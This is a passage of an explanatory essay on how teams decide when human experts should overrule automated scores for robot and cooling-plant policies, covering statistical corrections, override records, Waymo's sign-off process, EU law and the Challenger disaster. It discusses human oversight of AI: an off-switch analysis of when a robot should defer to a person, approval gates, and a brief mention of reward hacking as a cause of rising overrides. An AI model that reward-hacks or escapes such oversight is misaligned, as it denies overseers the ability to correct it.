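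Errors shared by the expert and the score do more harm when the two agree, because a team that assumes they are independent will count one mistake as two confirmations. An expert who can inspect the robot, or feel whether a part is loose, may therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate one who sees only the evaluator's video.

### What each mistake would cost

Let p be the chance that the new policy is better, B the cost of running a worse policy, and M the cost of missing a better one. Accepting the new policy costs (1 − p) × B on average and rejecting it costs p × M, so the team should accept it when

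p > B ÷ (B + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the team in the first example should keep the old policy, but only just. If missing an improvement is one and a half times as bad as running a worse policy, the threshold falls to 40%, and the same evidence supports switching to the new policy. If running a worse policy is nine times as bad as missing an improvement, the threshold is 90%. The formula gives all mistakes of one kind the same weight, so a team facing a small chance of a disaster should calculate that harm separately.

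### Correcting the score with a few expert labels

A team can often avoid choosing between expert and score by using the expert to measure the score's error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. For a success rate it is

corrected rate = automated rate on all runs − (automated rate − expert rate on the checked runs)

Suppose a classifier passes 80% of 1,000 runs. Experts check 50 of the runs at random. The classifier passed 40 of these and the experts pass 33, so it was 14 points too generous and the corrected rate is 66%. With n checked runs and N runs in all, the standard error is

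√(variance of (automated − expert) ÷ n + variance of automated ÷ N)

If the classifier wrongly passed 8 of the checked runs and wrongly failed 1, the error is 5.8 points, compared with 6.7 from the 50 expert labels alone. The 1,000 automated verdicts therefore reduce the error about as much as 17 more expert labels would. Even unlimited automated runs would only reduce it to 5.7 points, because having only 50 labels limits how precisely the classifier's mistakes can be measured.

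The checked runs must be a random sample of the runs in question. If the experts check only the runs that look odd, the correction will usually be too large. The classifier must also not have been trained on the same labels, which is easy to overlook because robotics teams routinely use human verdicts to train cheaper evaluators, as Wan and colleagues describe. Each policy needs its own checked runs, since the classifier's errors may favor one policy over the other. With 50 labels per policy, the standard error of the difference between two such policies is about 8 points.

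A poor classifier can make the corrected estimate worse than one based on the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the automated part by a number λ, estimated from the data, which is close to 0 when the automated verdicts predict the expert ones poorly. It describes the result as never worse than ignoring the automated verdicts, but Mani and colleagues showed that this holds only with many expert labels, because a small sample also gives a poor estimate of λ. For normally distributed data and n expert labels, the automated verdicts improve the estimate only if their correlation with the expert labels is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 with 50 labels and 0.35 with 10. The classifier in the example has a correlation of 0.59, so it would probably help.

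The same problem affects the weights in the previous example. Mani and colleagues note that methods for combining a biased estimate with an unbiased one do badly when the bias is about as large as the sampling error and must be estimated from the same small sample.

### Correcting a simulator

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied this correction to robots and called their method SureSim. They ran a policy on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and recreated each trial in a simulator with a 3D model of the same object in the same place. They then used the differences between the paired results to correct the results of a much larger set of simulations with other objects.

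| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

In the last case, the policy did well on almost everything, and the simulator could not predict the few differences. Badithela and colleagues advise checking that the paired differences vary less than the real results do before running a large simulation. In their tests with up to 50,000 simulated trials, the method's main version stopped improving after about 5,000.

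*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) found that SureSim did worse than a plain average of the real results when given 30 paired trials and 20 extra simulations. This is a weak test of SureSim, which had few extra simulations and was not extensively tuned, but many robot studies have no more than 30 real trials.

All these corrections treat the experts' labels as true. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) allows for errors in them. Software labels every case, two ordinary raters label a random sample, and a more careful process settles some of the cases in that sample. The method uses the settled cases to correct for the raters' errors, then uses the corrected ratings to correct for the software's. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, the error was 10% to 17% lower than with the settled cases alone, provided the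 raters' labels contained useful information.

The team may review a larger share of the cases where the expert and the score disagree, but it has to include some where they agree, because both can be wrong. It also has to know each case's chance of being selected so that it can weight the results. For example, a case with a one in four chance of selection counts four times.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to experts

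Correction fixes an average but doesn't change the individual verdicts. If each verdict matters, a team can accept the automated ones that are probably right and send the rest to experts, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends for robots.

The difficulty is choosing the confidence level above which nobody checks the automated verdict. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets this level so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a guaranteed rate. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases automatically.

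*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows how expert labels can justify such a rule. Experts check answers that the rule would have released, and a binomial test measures how likely it would be to find so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. With a 5% limit and a 5% risk of wrongly approving the rule, the experts need to find no errors in 59 cases, or at most one in 93. Testing several rules at once requires more cases.

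Disagreement between two low-effort sources can also trigger a review. In the robot benchmark *PhAIL* (2026), software counted successes from the gripper's sensor data and compared its count with the operator's log. They matched in 573 of 995 rollouts, and one person reviewed the other 422. This avoided more than half the reviewing, but nobody would have noticed a mistake that the software and the operator shared.

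If the aim is an accurate average at low cost, the experts should check some of the confident cases too. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, show that the best chance of review is proportional to the typical size of the automated error in such cases, up to a point beyond which experts should review everything. When the team cannot tell easy cases from hard ones, the best share to review at random is

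√((automated cost ÷ expert cost) × E ÷ (variance of expert labels − E))

where E is the average squared difference between automated and expert labels. For the classifier above, E is 9/50 = 0.18 and the variance of the expert labels is 0.224. If an automated run and its verdict cost a hundredth of an expert label, experts should review about 20% of the runs. When E is nearly as large as the variance of the expert labels, the automated verdicts are not worth using at all.

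### A limited live trial

When mistakes are minor and reversible, a live trial like those at the cooling plants adds a third estimate, which has almost no systematic error for the conditions the trial covers.

In the first example, a trial with about 470 live rollouts of each robot policy would have a sampling error of 3 points and get 73% of the weight. If it showed the new policy 3 points ahead, the combined estimate would move from −0.65 to +2.0 points, and the new policy's chance of being better would rise from 45% to 78%.

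The team should fix the length of the trial in advance or use a sequential test, which stays valid no matter how often the team checks the results. If the team runs an ordinary test every evening and stops at the first favourable result, it will accept too many policies that are no better.

### Testing whether the experts know something extra

Experts can be less accurate than a score and still know something that would improve it. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this. They pair cases that look identical to the algorithm, randomly swap the experts' decisions within pairs, and count the errors. Swapping should make no difference on average if the experts know nothing beyond the algorithm's inputs, so if it nearly always adds errors, the experts could tell apart cases that the algorithm could not.

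One study compared doctors' decisions with a standard risk score for 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. The score adds up points for nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, and 55% of their decisions were right in hindsight. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99%.

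The doctors still knew something that the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed an error in 2. One possible reason is that doctors can ask about blood thinners, which the score doesn't include.

A team can run the same test on an evaluator by pairing rollouts that have the same score and known real outcomes. Suppose that in 30 pairs one rollout succeeded, the other failed, and the experts passed only one. If they passed the successful one in 22 pairs, a result that good would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Alur and colleagues warn that the test does not cover goals other than accuracy, or cases where the expert's decision changes the outcome.

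Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that the test measures the wrong thing for deployment, because extra knowledge is worth obtaining only if it could change what the team does. They paired an X-ray model with five radiologists on 500 chest images and varied the rewards for correct decisions. In the tenth of cases where a radiologist disagreed most with the model, the radiologist's opinion would have left the best action unchanged 11% of the time when the rewards were equal. With the same readings, this rose to 97% when correctly leaving a healthy patient untreated was worth five times as much as correctly treating a sick one.

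Before asking the experts, evaluators can use the weighting model to check whether the experts' answer could reverse the decision. With equal costs and a score of +4, the experts would have to report a difference below −4 × 73 ÷ 36.25 = −8.1 to reverse it, which is possible. With a score of +20, they would have to report a difference below −40, so their time is better spent on another policy.

Shah and colleagues found that closeness to the decision threshold was a good guide for choosing which cases to review. Adding a prediction of the radiologist's answer clearly improved the results only when the rewards were equal.

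### When it pays to defer to a fallible person

So far the expert's opinion has been one input to a calculation. A team might instead let the expert make the final decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a similar choice. A robot can take an action worth U to a person, but is unsure of U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

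If the person always chooses correctly, proposing the action is never worse than the alternatives. A fallible person allows it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's estimate of U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

σ² × (average rise in the chance of approval per unit of U) − |μ| × (chance that the person reverses the robot's choice)

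A robot does better by deferring to a person when it is uncertain about an action's value and the person's decisions closely reflect its real value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the contrasting example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery. The toddler should not have an off switch, because the car's estimate of what to do is fairly reliable and the toddler's decisions are not.

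For a policy decision, μ is the score's estimate of the improvement and σ is its total error. Suppose the score is +4.

| Score's total error | Expert's β | Chance that the expert accepts a policy 4 points worse | Effect of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 12% | Gains about 0.6 points |
| 6 | 10 | 40% | Loses about 0.8 points |
| 1 | 2 | 12% | Loses about 0.5 points |

A good expert who helps when the score is unreliable does harm when it is precise, so the team has to state the score's error honestly. If the team understates the error, it will ignore experts who could have corrected the score. If it exaggerates the error to be safe, it will refer everything to them, which is wasteful, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also points out.

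The game leaves out any other way of learning U. In practice, a team can often correct the score or run a trial first, and either is usually better than handing the whole decision to one person.

### Conditions for overriding

Downward and upward overrides need different amounts of evidence because one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose running a worse policy is nine times as bad as missing a better one, so the team wants a 90% chance of improvement, and the errors are the same as in the first example. The experts can then block a policy that scores +10 by reporting −1.1 or lower, but they would have to report about +39 to release one that scores −10.

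Any one of these is enough for a downward override:

- The policy breaks a firm safety limit, or an expert identifies a seriously harmful behaviour that other people can find in the logs or video and that is likely to happen again.
- The evaluator has a demonstrated fault on rollouts like these, and the corrected score no longer passes.
- The combined evidence puts the chance of improvement below the threshold.

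An upward override should meet all of these:

- Someone can say why the failing score is wrong, and experts who had not seen the score have confirmed it on a random sample. The cooling plants' over-strict limits are a good example.
- The corrected score passes even at the pessimistic end of its confidence interval.
- No safety limit stands in the way, unless the people responsible for the limit agree that it is wrong.
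- The policy can start in a limited trial, and operators can quickly return to the old one.

The score should stand when the evaluator has done well on similar rollouts, the policy was not trained on that evaluator, and the experts are only weighing the same facts differently. Under those conditions, people who overruled formulas mostly made the results worse. The score should also stand when the objection concerns something the formula already counts, or when it rests on a few rollouts and more rollouts would be unlikely to change the decision. When the choice is between several policies and the evaluator's MMRV guarantees a small regret, experts can gain little by disputing the ranking.

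The main objection to this asymmetry is that it favors the old policy, which may be the more dangerous one. If a new driving policy would prevent fatal crashes, a rule that blocks it is not cautious, because more people die with each month spent proving the policy.

The objection is valid against any rule that favours the old policy simply because it is old. But in the formula, M includes the harm the old policy does while it stays in use. If keeping a dangerous old policy does three times as much harm as running a worse new one, the threshold is 25% instead of 90%, and the team should accept the new policy on fairly weak evidence. The stricter conditions for an upward override suit the usual case, in which the old policy works acceptably and the new one could fail in unfamiliar ways.

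A strict rule also blocks less as evidence accumulates. When Cho and Sun tested their method on questions about financial reports, the share of answers it released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts labelled more cases. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, against a limit of 5%, so the rule was still stricter than it needed to be, and experts had to handle three quarters of the questions. A team with a dangerous old policy should therefore spend its experts' time on the new policy first.

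## Carrying out and recording an override

Once a team decides to overrule a score, someone has to give the order, change what runs on the real system and write down why. It is easier to agree on how to do this before the first disagreement. Otherwise, the team will argue about the procedure and the policy at the same time, often close to a deadline.

### Who may overrule

The team should name the people who can overrule a score before anyone knows the next score. Releasing a policy that failed the evaluation takes stronger evidence than blocking one that passed, so a release could also require two signatures. Any qualified expert could be allowed to block a policy for a few days.

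American airlines work under a similar rule. A scheduled flight cannot depart without a dispatch release signed by the captain and the dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground. Section 121.663 of the Federal Aviation Regulations allows them to sign only if both believe the flight will be safe, so either can stop the flight by refusing. Two signatures on a control policy would add much less if both signers had only read the same score.

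Deciding on an override and checking it afterwards are separate jobs. If one person did both, nobody else would look at a bad override. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It concerns companies that build general-purpose AI models, but a similar division could work for a cooling plant. The plant manager might decide on overrides, an engineer track what happens next, and an auditor from another site check the work of both, with a senior manager responsible for the whole arrangement.

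### Human sign-off at Waymo

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides whether a new version of its driving system may carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo assesses each version on twelve criteria, such as predicted collision rates, obedience to traffic rules and cybersecurity. The expert responsible for each criterion reports on how the version did. A steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust a target to suit a result.

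No formula combines the twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet combine all the risks of such a complex system into one number, so people have to weigh them. A single failing indicator seldom blocks a release, although single events have done so. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gave expert judgement a similar role five years earlier.

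The board therefore has no overall automated verdict to overturn. Its judgement is a normal part of every release, so an expert with doubts does not have to ask for an exception. But outsiders cannot tell when the board accepted a version despite a bad number. Favarò and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, publish no targets and do not report how often the board has refused a version or rejected a recommendation. A separate team writes the safety case, the documented argument that the whole process is sound. Another reviewer, also internal, checks that team's work for bias.

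Other companies may do it differently. According to Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025), the industry has no consensus on how to show that a self-driving car is ready.

### What runs in the meantime

If the new policy has not started running, a downward override leaves the old one in place. If the new policy is already running when the experts object, the team can monitor it more closely, restrict it or return to a proven controller.

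Restricting a policy is useful when the experts object to using it only in some conditions. A cooling policy that they distrust in hot weather could run on days below 25 °C, with the old controller running on other days. When Waymo's Safety Board approves a version, it similarly sets how fast the version spreads through the fleet, how many miles it may drive and how those miles are divided between cities. A cap on miles limits the harm even if the evaluation was wrong. If a version caused one serious crash per million miles, a limit of 50,000 miles would keep the expected number of serious crashes to 0.05.

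Returning to the old controller works only if the switch is safe. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a layer of software that checks each action a robot proposes and can pause the robot, stop it, return it to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person. The return to a safe state succeeded only 53% of the time. Some actions had no earlier state to go back to, and when there was one, the attempt worked about nine times in ten. These rates come from settings in the simulation, so they don't predict how often a real robot would succeed. But a real robot can also do things it can't undo, such as dropping a glass. A team should rehearse the switch before release, under difficult conditions as well as easy ones. For a cooling plant, difficult conditions could mean a hot afternoon at full load.

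### What to write down

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisation chart does not prove that anyone oversees an AI system. It recommends naming the reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers a review and where a problem goes next, and keeping a record of what happened. An entry for an overruled score could look like this invented one:

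| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Cooling policy 14, energy evaluator 3 |
| Score | Pass: 6% less energy than policy 13 |
| Decision | Downward override; policy 13 keeps running |
| Reason | Policy 14 starts the chillers too often |
| Evidence | 40 pairs of days, judged by three engineers who had not seen the score |
| Prediction | More than 12 starts a day in a trial, against 4 with policy 13 |
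| Disagreement | One engineer thinks the extra wear is negligible |
| Decided by | Operations manager |
| Expires | 1 March, or when the policy or evaluator changes |
| Reviewer | Chief engineer of another site |

The prediction is the easiest entry to leave out and probably the most useful. Anyone can check a prediction of more than 12 chiller starts a day by counting them, but "starts the chillers too often" is hard to prove wrong. The team should also keep the logs or videos themselves, because it will need them to test a revised evaluator.

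An override needs an expiry date because it applies only to one version of the policy, one version of the evaluator and certain conditions. Waymo likewise approves a specific combination of hardware and software for a specific deployment. Without an expiry date, reviewers can remain biased against a whole type of policy after rejecting one example, or exempt an accepted policy from the test permanently.

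When an override expires, the overruled score should not automatically take effect again. Otherwise, a policy that experts had rejected as dangerous could start running because nobody reviewed the override in time. It is safer to keep or restore the proven controller until someone decides again. The expiry date should also allow enough time to collect evidence. A tripling of chiller starts shows up within days, but a dispute about 2% of the energy bill may take a season to settle.

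The reviewer should be someone who took no part in the decision, and should judge the recorded reason before learning the outcome. Otherwise the reviewer will judge the override by its outcome, which may have been due to luck.

### Turning an override into a better evaluator

If the chiller complaint was right, the experts should not have to make it again about policy 15. The team can build it into the evaluator in three ways:

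- **A constraint.** The evaluator fails any policy that starts a chiller more than, say, twice an hour. This requires a measurement and someone willing to choose the number, and the number may be too strict, as many of the cooling plants' limits were.
- **A test case.** The team saves the disputed days and requires any future evaluator to prefer the old policy on them. This works even if nobody can state the rule.
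- **A training label.** The experts' choices become examples for a learned evaluator. It needs many of them, and they should include cases where the experts agreed with the score.

Any of these changes can also make previously correct verdicts wrong. Before adopting a revised evaluator, the team should use it to rescore old policies whose real results are known. If a new limit corrects three mistaken passes but fails five policies that ran well for years, it needs more work. Waymo usually introduces a new criterion for information only, and counts it towards approval after an internal review. Qin and colleagues suggest refining rules using logs and wrongly rejected requests, though they have not tested this.

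A learned evaluator may reproduce one expert's personal preferences as well as their expertise. If most of the labels come from an engineer who dislikes unfamiliar combinations of pumps, the retrained evaluator will start rejecting policies that use them, and the engineer will have less reason to overrule it. The falling override rate will then look like progress, even though the scores may be no closer to real performance.

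To detect whether the evaluator has learned one engineer's personal preference, the team can compare it with experts whose labels it has never seen. If it agrees with the engineer on 95% of new pairs but with two colleagues on only 70%, while the colleagues agree with each other on 85%, it has probably learned a personal preference. That preference might still be correct, so the team also needs measured results such as energy use, breakdowns and complaints. If the experts want different things, the choice between them should not depend on who labelled the most videos.

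### Watching the override rate

The share of scores that experts overrule is easy to count but hard to interpret. Let *e* be the share of the evaluator's verdicts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong verdicts that the experts overturn, and *f* the share of correct verdicts that they overturn. Then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Two groups of experts can have the same override rate even if one group's overrides are right far more often. Suppose 10% of the automated verdicts are wrong. If one group overturns 70% of the wrong verdicts and 5% of the correct ones, its override rate is 11.5%, and 61% of its overrides are right. A group that overturns 25% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the correct ones has the same override rate, but only 22% of its overrides are right.

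A very high override rate may mean that the evaluator is out of date, that it measures something the experts care little about, or that they distrust any score. A sudden rise after a policy has been trained further is especially concerning because it may indicate reward hacking. If experts overturn most verdicts, the team is paying for an automated evaluation but relying on the human one.

A very low override rate is just as ambiguous. The evaluator may be excellent, or the experts may be approving whatever it passes because of automation bias or because an override requires a week of paperwork. The team can check by including old cases whose scores are known to be wrong, without telling the experts. An expert who normally catches half of such errors has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing ten in a row.

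The team should count downward and upward overrides separately. It should expect more downward ones if releasing a failed policy takes stronger evidence than blocking a passed one. But if the evaluator is known to fail many good policies and the experts never overturn a fail, they may be reviewing only the passes. Upward overrides that cluster just before product launches suggest commercial pressure.

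Here is an invented log for a company that scored 60 new cooling policies in a year. The evaluator passed 40 and failed 20. Where it could do so safely, the company later tested the rejected policies on alternate days.

| | Score | Override | Expert's reason | What happened later | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Reject | Starts chillers too often | Three times as many starts in a trial | Expert |
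| 2 | Pass | Reject | Unfamiliar pump combination | Trial used 6% less energy, no faults | Score |
| 3 | Fail | Accept | The limit it broke is too strict | Three months without a complaint | Expert |
| 4 | Pass | Reject | Starts chillers too often | Twice as many starts in a trial | Expert |
| 5 | Pass | Reject | "Doesn't feel right" | Trial used 4% less energy, no faults | Score |
| 6 | Pass | Reject | Rooms too humid | New sensors confirmed it in a trial | Expert |
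| 7 | Pass | Reject | Will waste energy in August | No trial | Unknown |
| 8 | Fail | Accept | A broken sensor lowered the score | Passed with a new sensor | Expert |
| 9 | Pass | Reject | Unfamiliar pump combination | Trial used 5% less energy, no faults | Score |
| 10 | Pass | Reject | Starts chillers too often | No trial | Unknown |

The experts overturned 20% of the passes and 10% of the fails. They were right in five of the eight cases with a known result, but with so few cases, their true success rate could be from about 25% to 92%. That range is too wide to justify giving them more or less authority.

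The reasons are more useful. Both of the complaints about chiller starts that were checked were correct, so the company should add chiller starts to the evaluator and would probably be right to leave the tenth policy switched off. Both objections to unfamiliar pump combinations were wrong, and the engineers may just need practice with those combinations. The objection given without a reason was also wrong, though a single case is weak evidence.

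The log also leaves out the 50 scores that nobody overruled. The experts may have missed mistakes among the other 32 passes, so the company should also check a random sample of those.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is not yet in force and may never apply directly to most of the machines discussed here. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the article's starting date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company that retrains its policy every month will need to know whether retraining counts as such a change.

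How the article reaches a control policy depends on the machine:

- A drug-dosing policy sold as a medical device can come under Article 14 directly, from August 2028.
- Factory robots count as machinery, which the 2026 regulation took out of the Act's direct reach. The Commission has to write matching requirements into machinery law, also by August 2028.
- Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, into which the EU plans to bring similar requirements.
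- A cooling policy that only saves energy probably falls outside, because the regulation does not treat optimising performance as a safety function. It could still be covered if a malfunction would endanger people or property.

Qin and colleagues write that the Act classes autonomous systems in physical environments as high-risk, which is too broad.

Where Article 14 does apply, it covers operation much more clearly than evaluation. The European Commission's consolidated text requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". A doctor must therefore be able to ignore a dose that the software recommends. But the evaluator that scored the dosing policy before release is usually separate software, and the policy was not yet in use. Article 2(8) of the Act also excludes testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests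 in real-world conditions. An expert who wants to overrule a score before release therefore probably cannot rely on Article 14 and needs authority from the company's own rules.

An evaluator that approves each action while the machine is running, however, may itself be a safety component. A company probably could not avoid the AI Act by calling its release evaluator a research tool, because the exemption shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers only systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development.

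The Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). A company could sensibly apply the same standard to the people who sign off its evaluations, even where the law does not require it.

### Pressure on the expert

An expert with formal authority to overrule a good score may still find it hard to use, because doing so delays a product and annoys the people who built it. People also blame the expert personally if the override turns out to be wrong, whereas they blame the evaluator if the expert accepts the score and the policy fails. Requiring a signature and a reason for following a disputed score, as well as for overruling it, is a partial remedy.

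The 1986 report of the presidential commission on the space shuttle Challenger describes the effects of such pressure on engineers who had to defend a judgement against managers who wanted numbers, though no automated evaluator was involved. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching with the rubber seals colder than 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that he was asked to quantify his concern and could not.

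Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection. The commission concluded that Thiokol did so at NASA's urging, against its own engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. A seal failed the next day, and all seven crew members died.

The head of engineering testified that the company, which normally had to prove that a launch was safe, had ended up trying to prove that this one would fail. A team can guard against this reversal by writing down in advance which side has to produce the evidence. The commission also found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' original advice or their continued opposition. The override record should therefore include any disagreement, and the person who signs the record should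 have to read it.

The managers had some reason to question the engineers' evidence, since seals had also suffered damage on a warm day. But the engineers had concentrated on the flights with damage. The commission found a clear link between cold and damage in the full record, which included the flights without damage. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done that analysis. An organisation that wants numbers from its experts should give them the time and help to produce them, and hold the launch until the numbers are ready.

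### Testing the approver as well as the gate

Many companies will build the expert's authority into software, so that a risky action or a new policy cannot go ahead without approval. Qin and colleagues tested an approval gate like this in their robot simulation. In a space shared with people, the robot requested medium- and high-risk actions, some with approval and some without. The gate blocked every unapproved high-risk request, and when they removed it, all of those requests went through.

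This shows that the software worked as its designers intended, but not that the gate made the robot safer, because no person took part and the simulation assigned approvals at random. If an approver said yes to everything, the gate would still get a perfect result, and every dangerous request would go ahead. If a coin toss decided approvals, half the dangerous requests would go ahead. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test human judgement and leave that to a later study.

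A team needs to know what share of dangerous requests its approvers refuse and what share of harmless ones they refuse by mistake. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that regulators will face a similar choice between a simple checklist and much more expensive experiments on whether human oversight is effective. A checklist would confirm that the approval gate exists and that someone has the authority to use it.

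A company can test its approvers by giving them old cases with known outcomes, mixed in with their normal work and under the usual time limits. The test needs a fair number of cases. If an approver lets through 3 of 10 dangerous cases, their true error rate on such cases could be from about 7% to 65%. With 30 out of 100, the range narrows to about 21% to 40%. Some of the cases should arrive late on a Friday with a launch planned for Monday, because an approver who does well on a quiet morning may do worse under that pressure.
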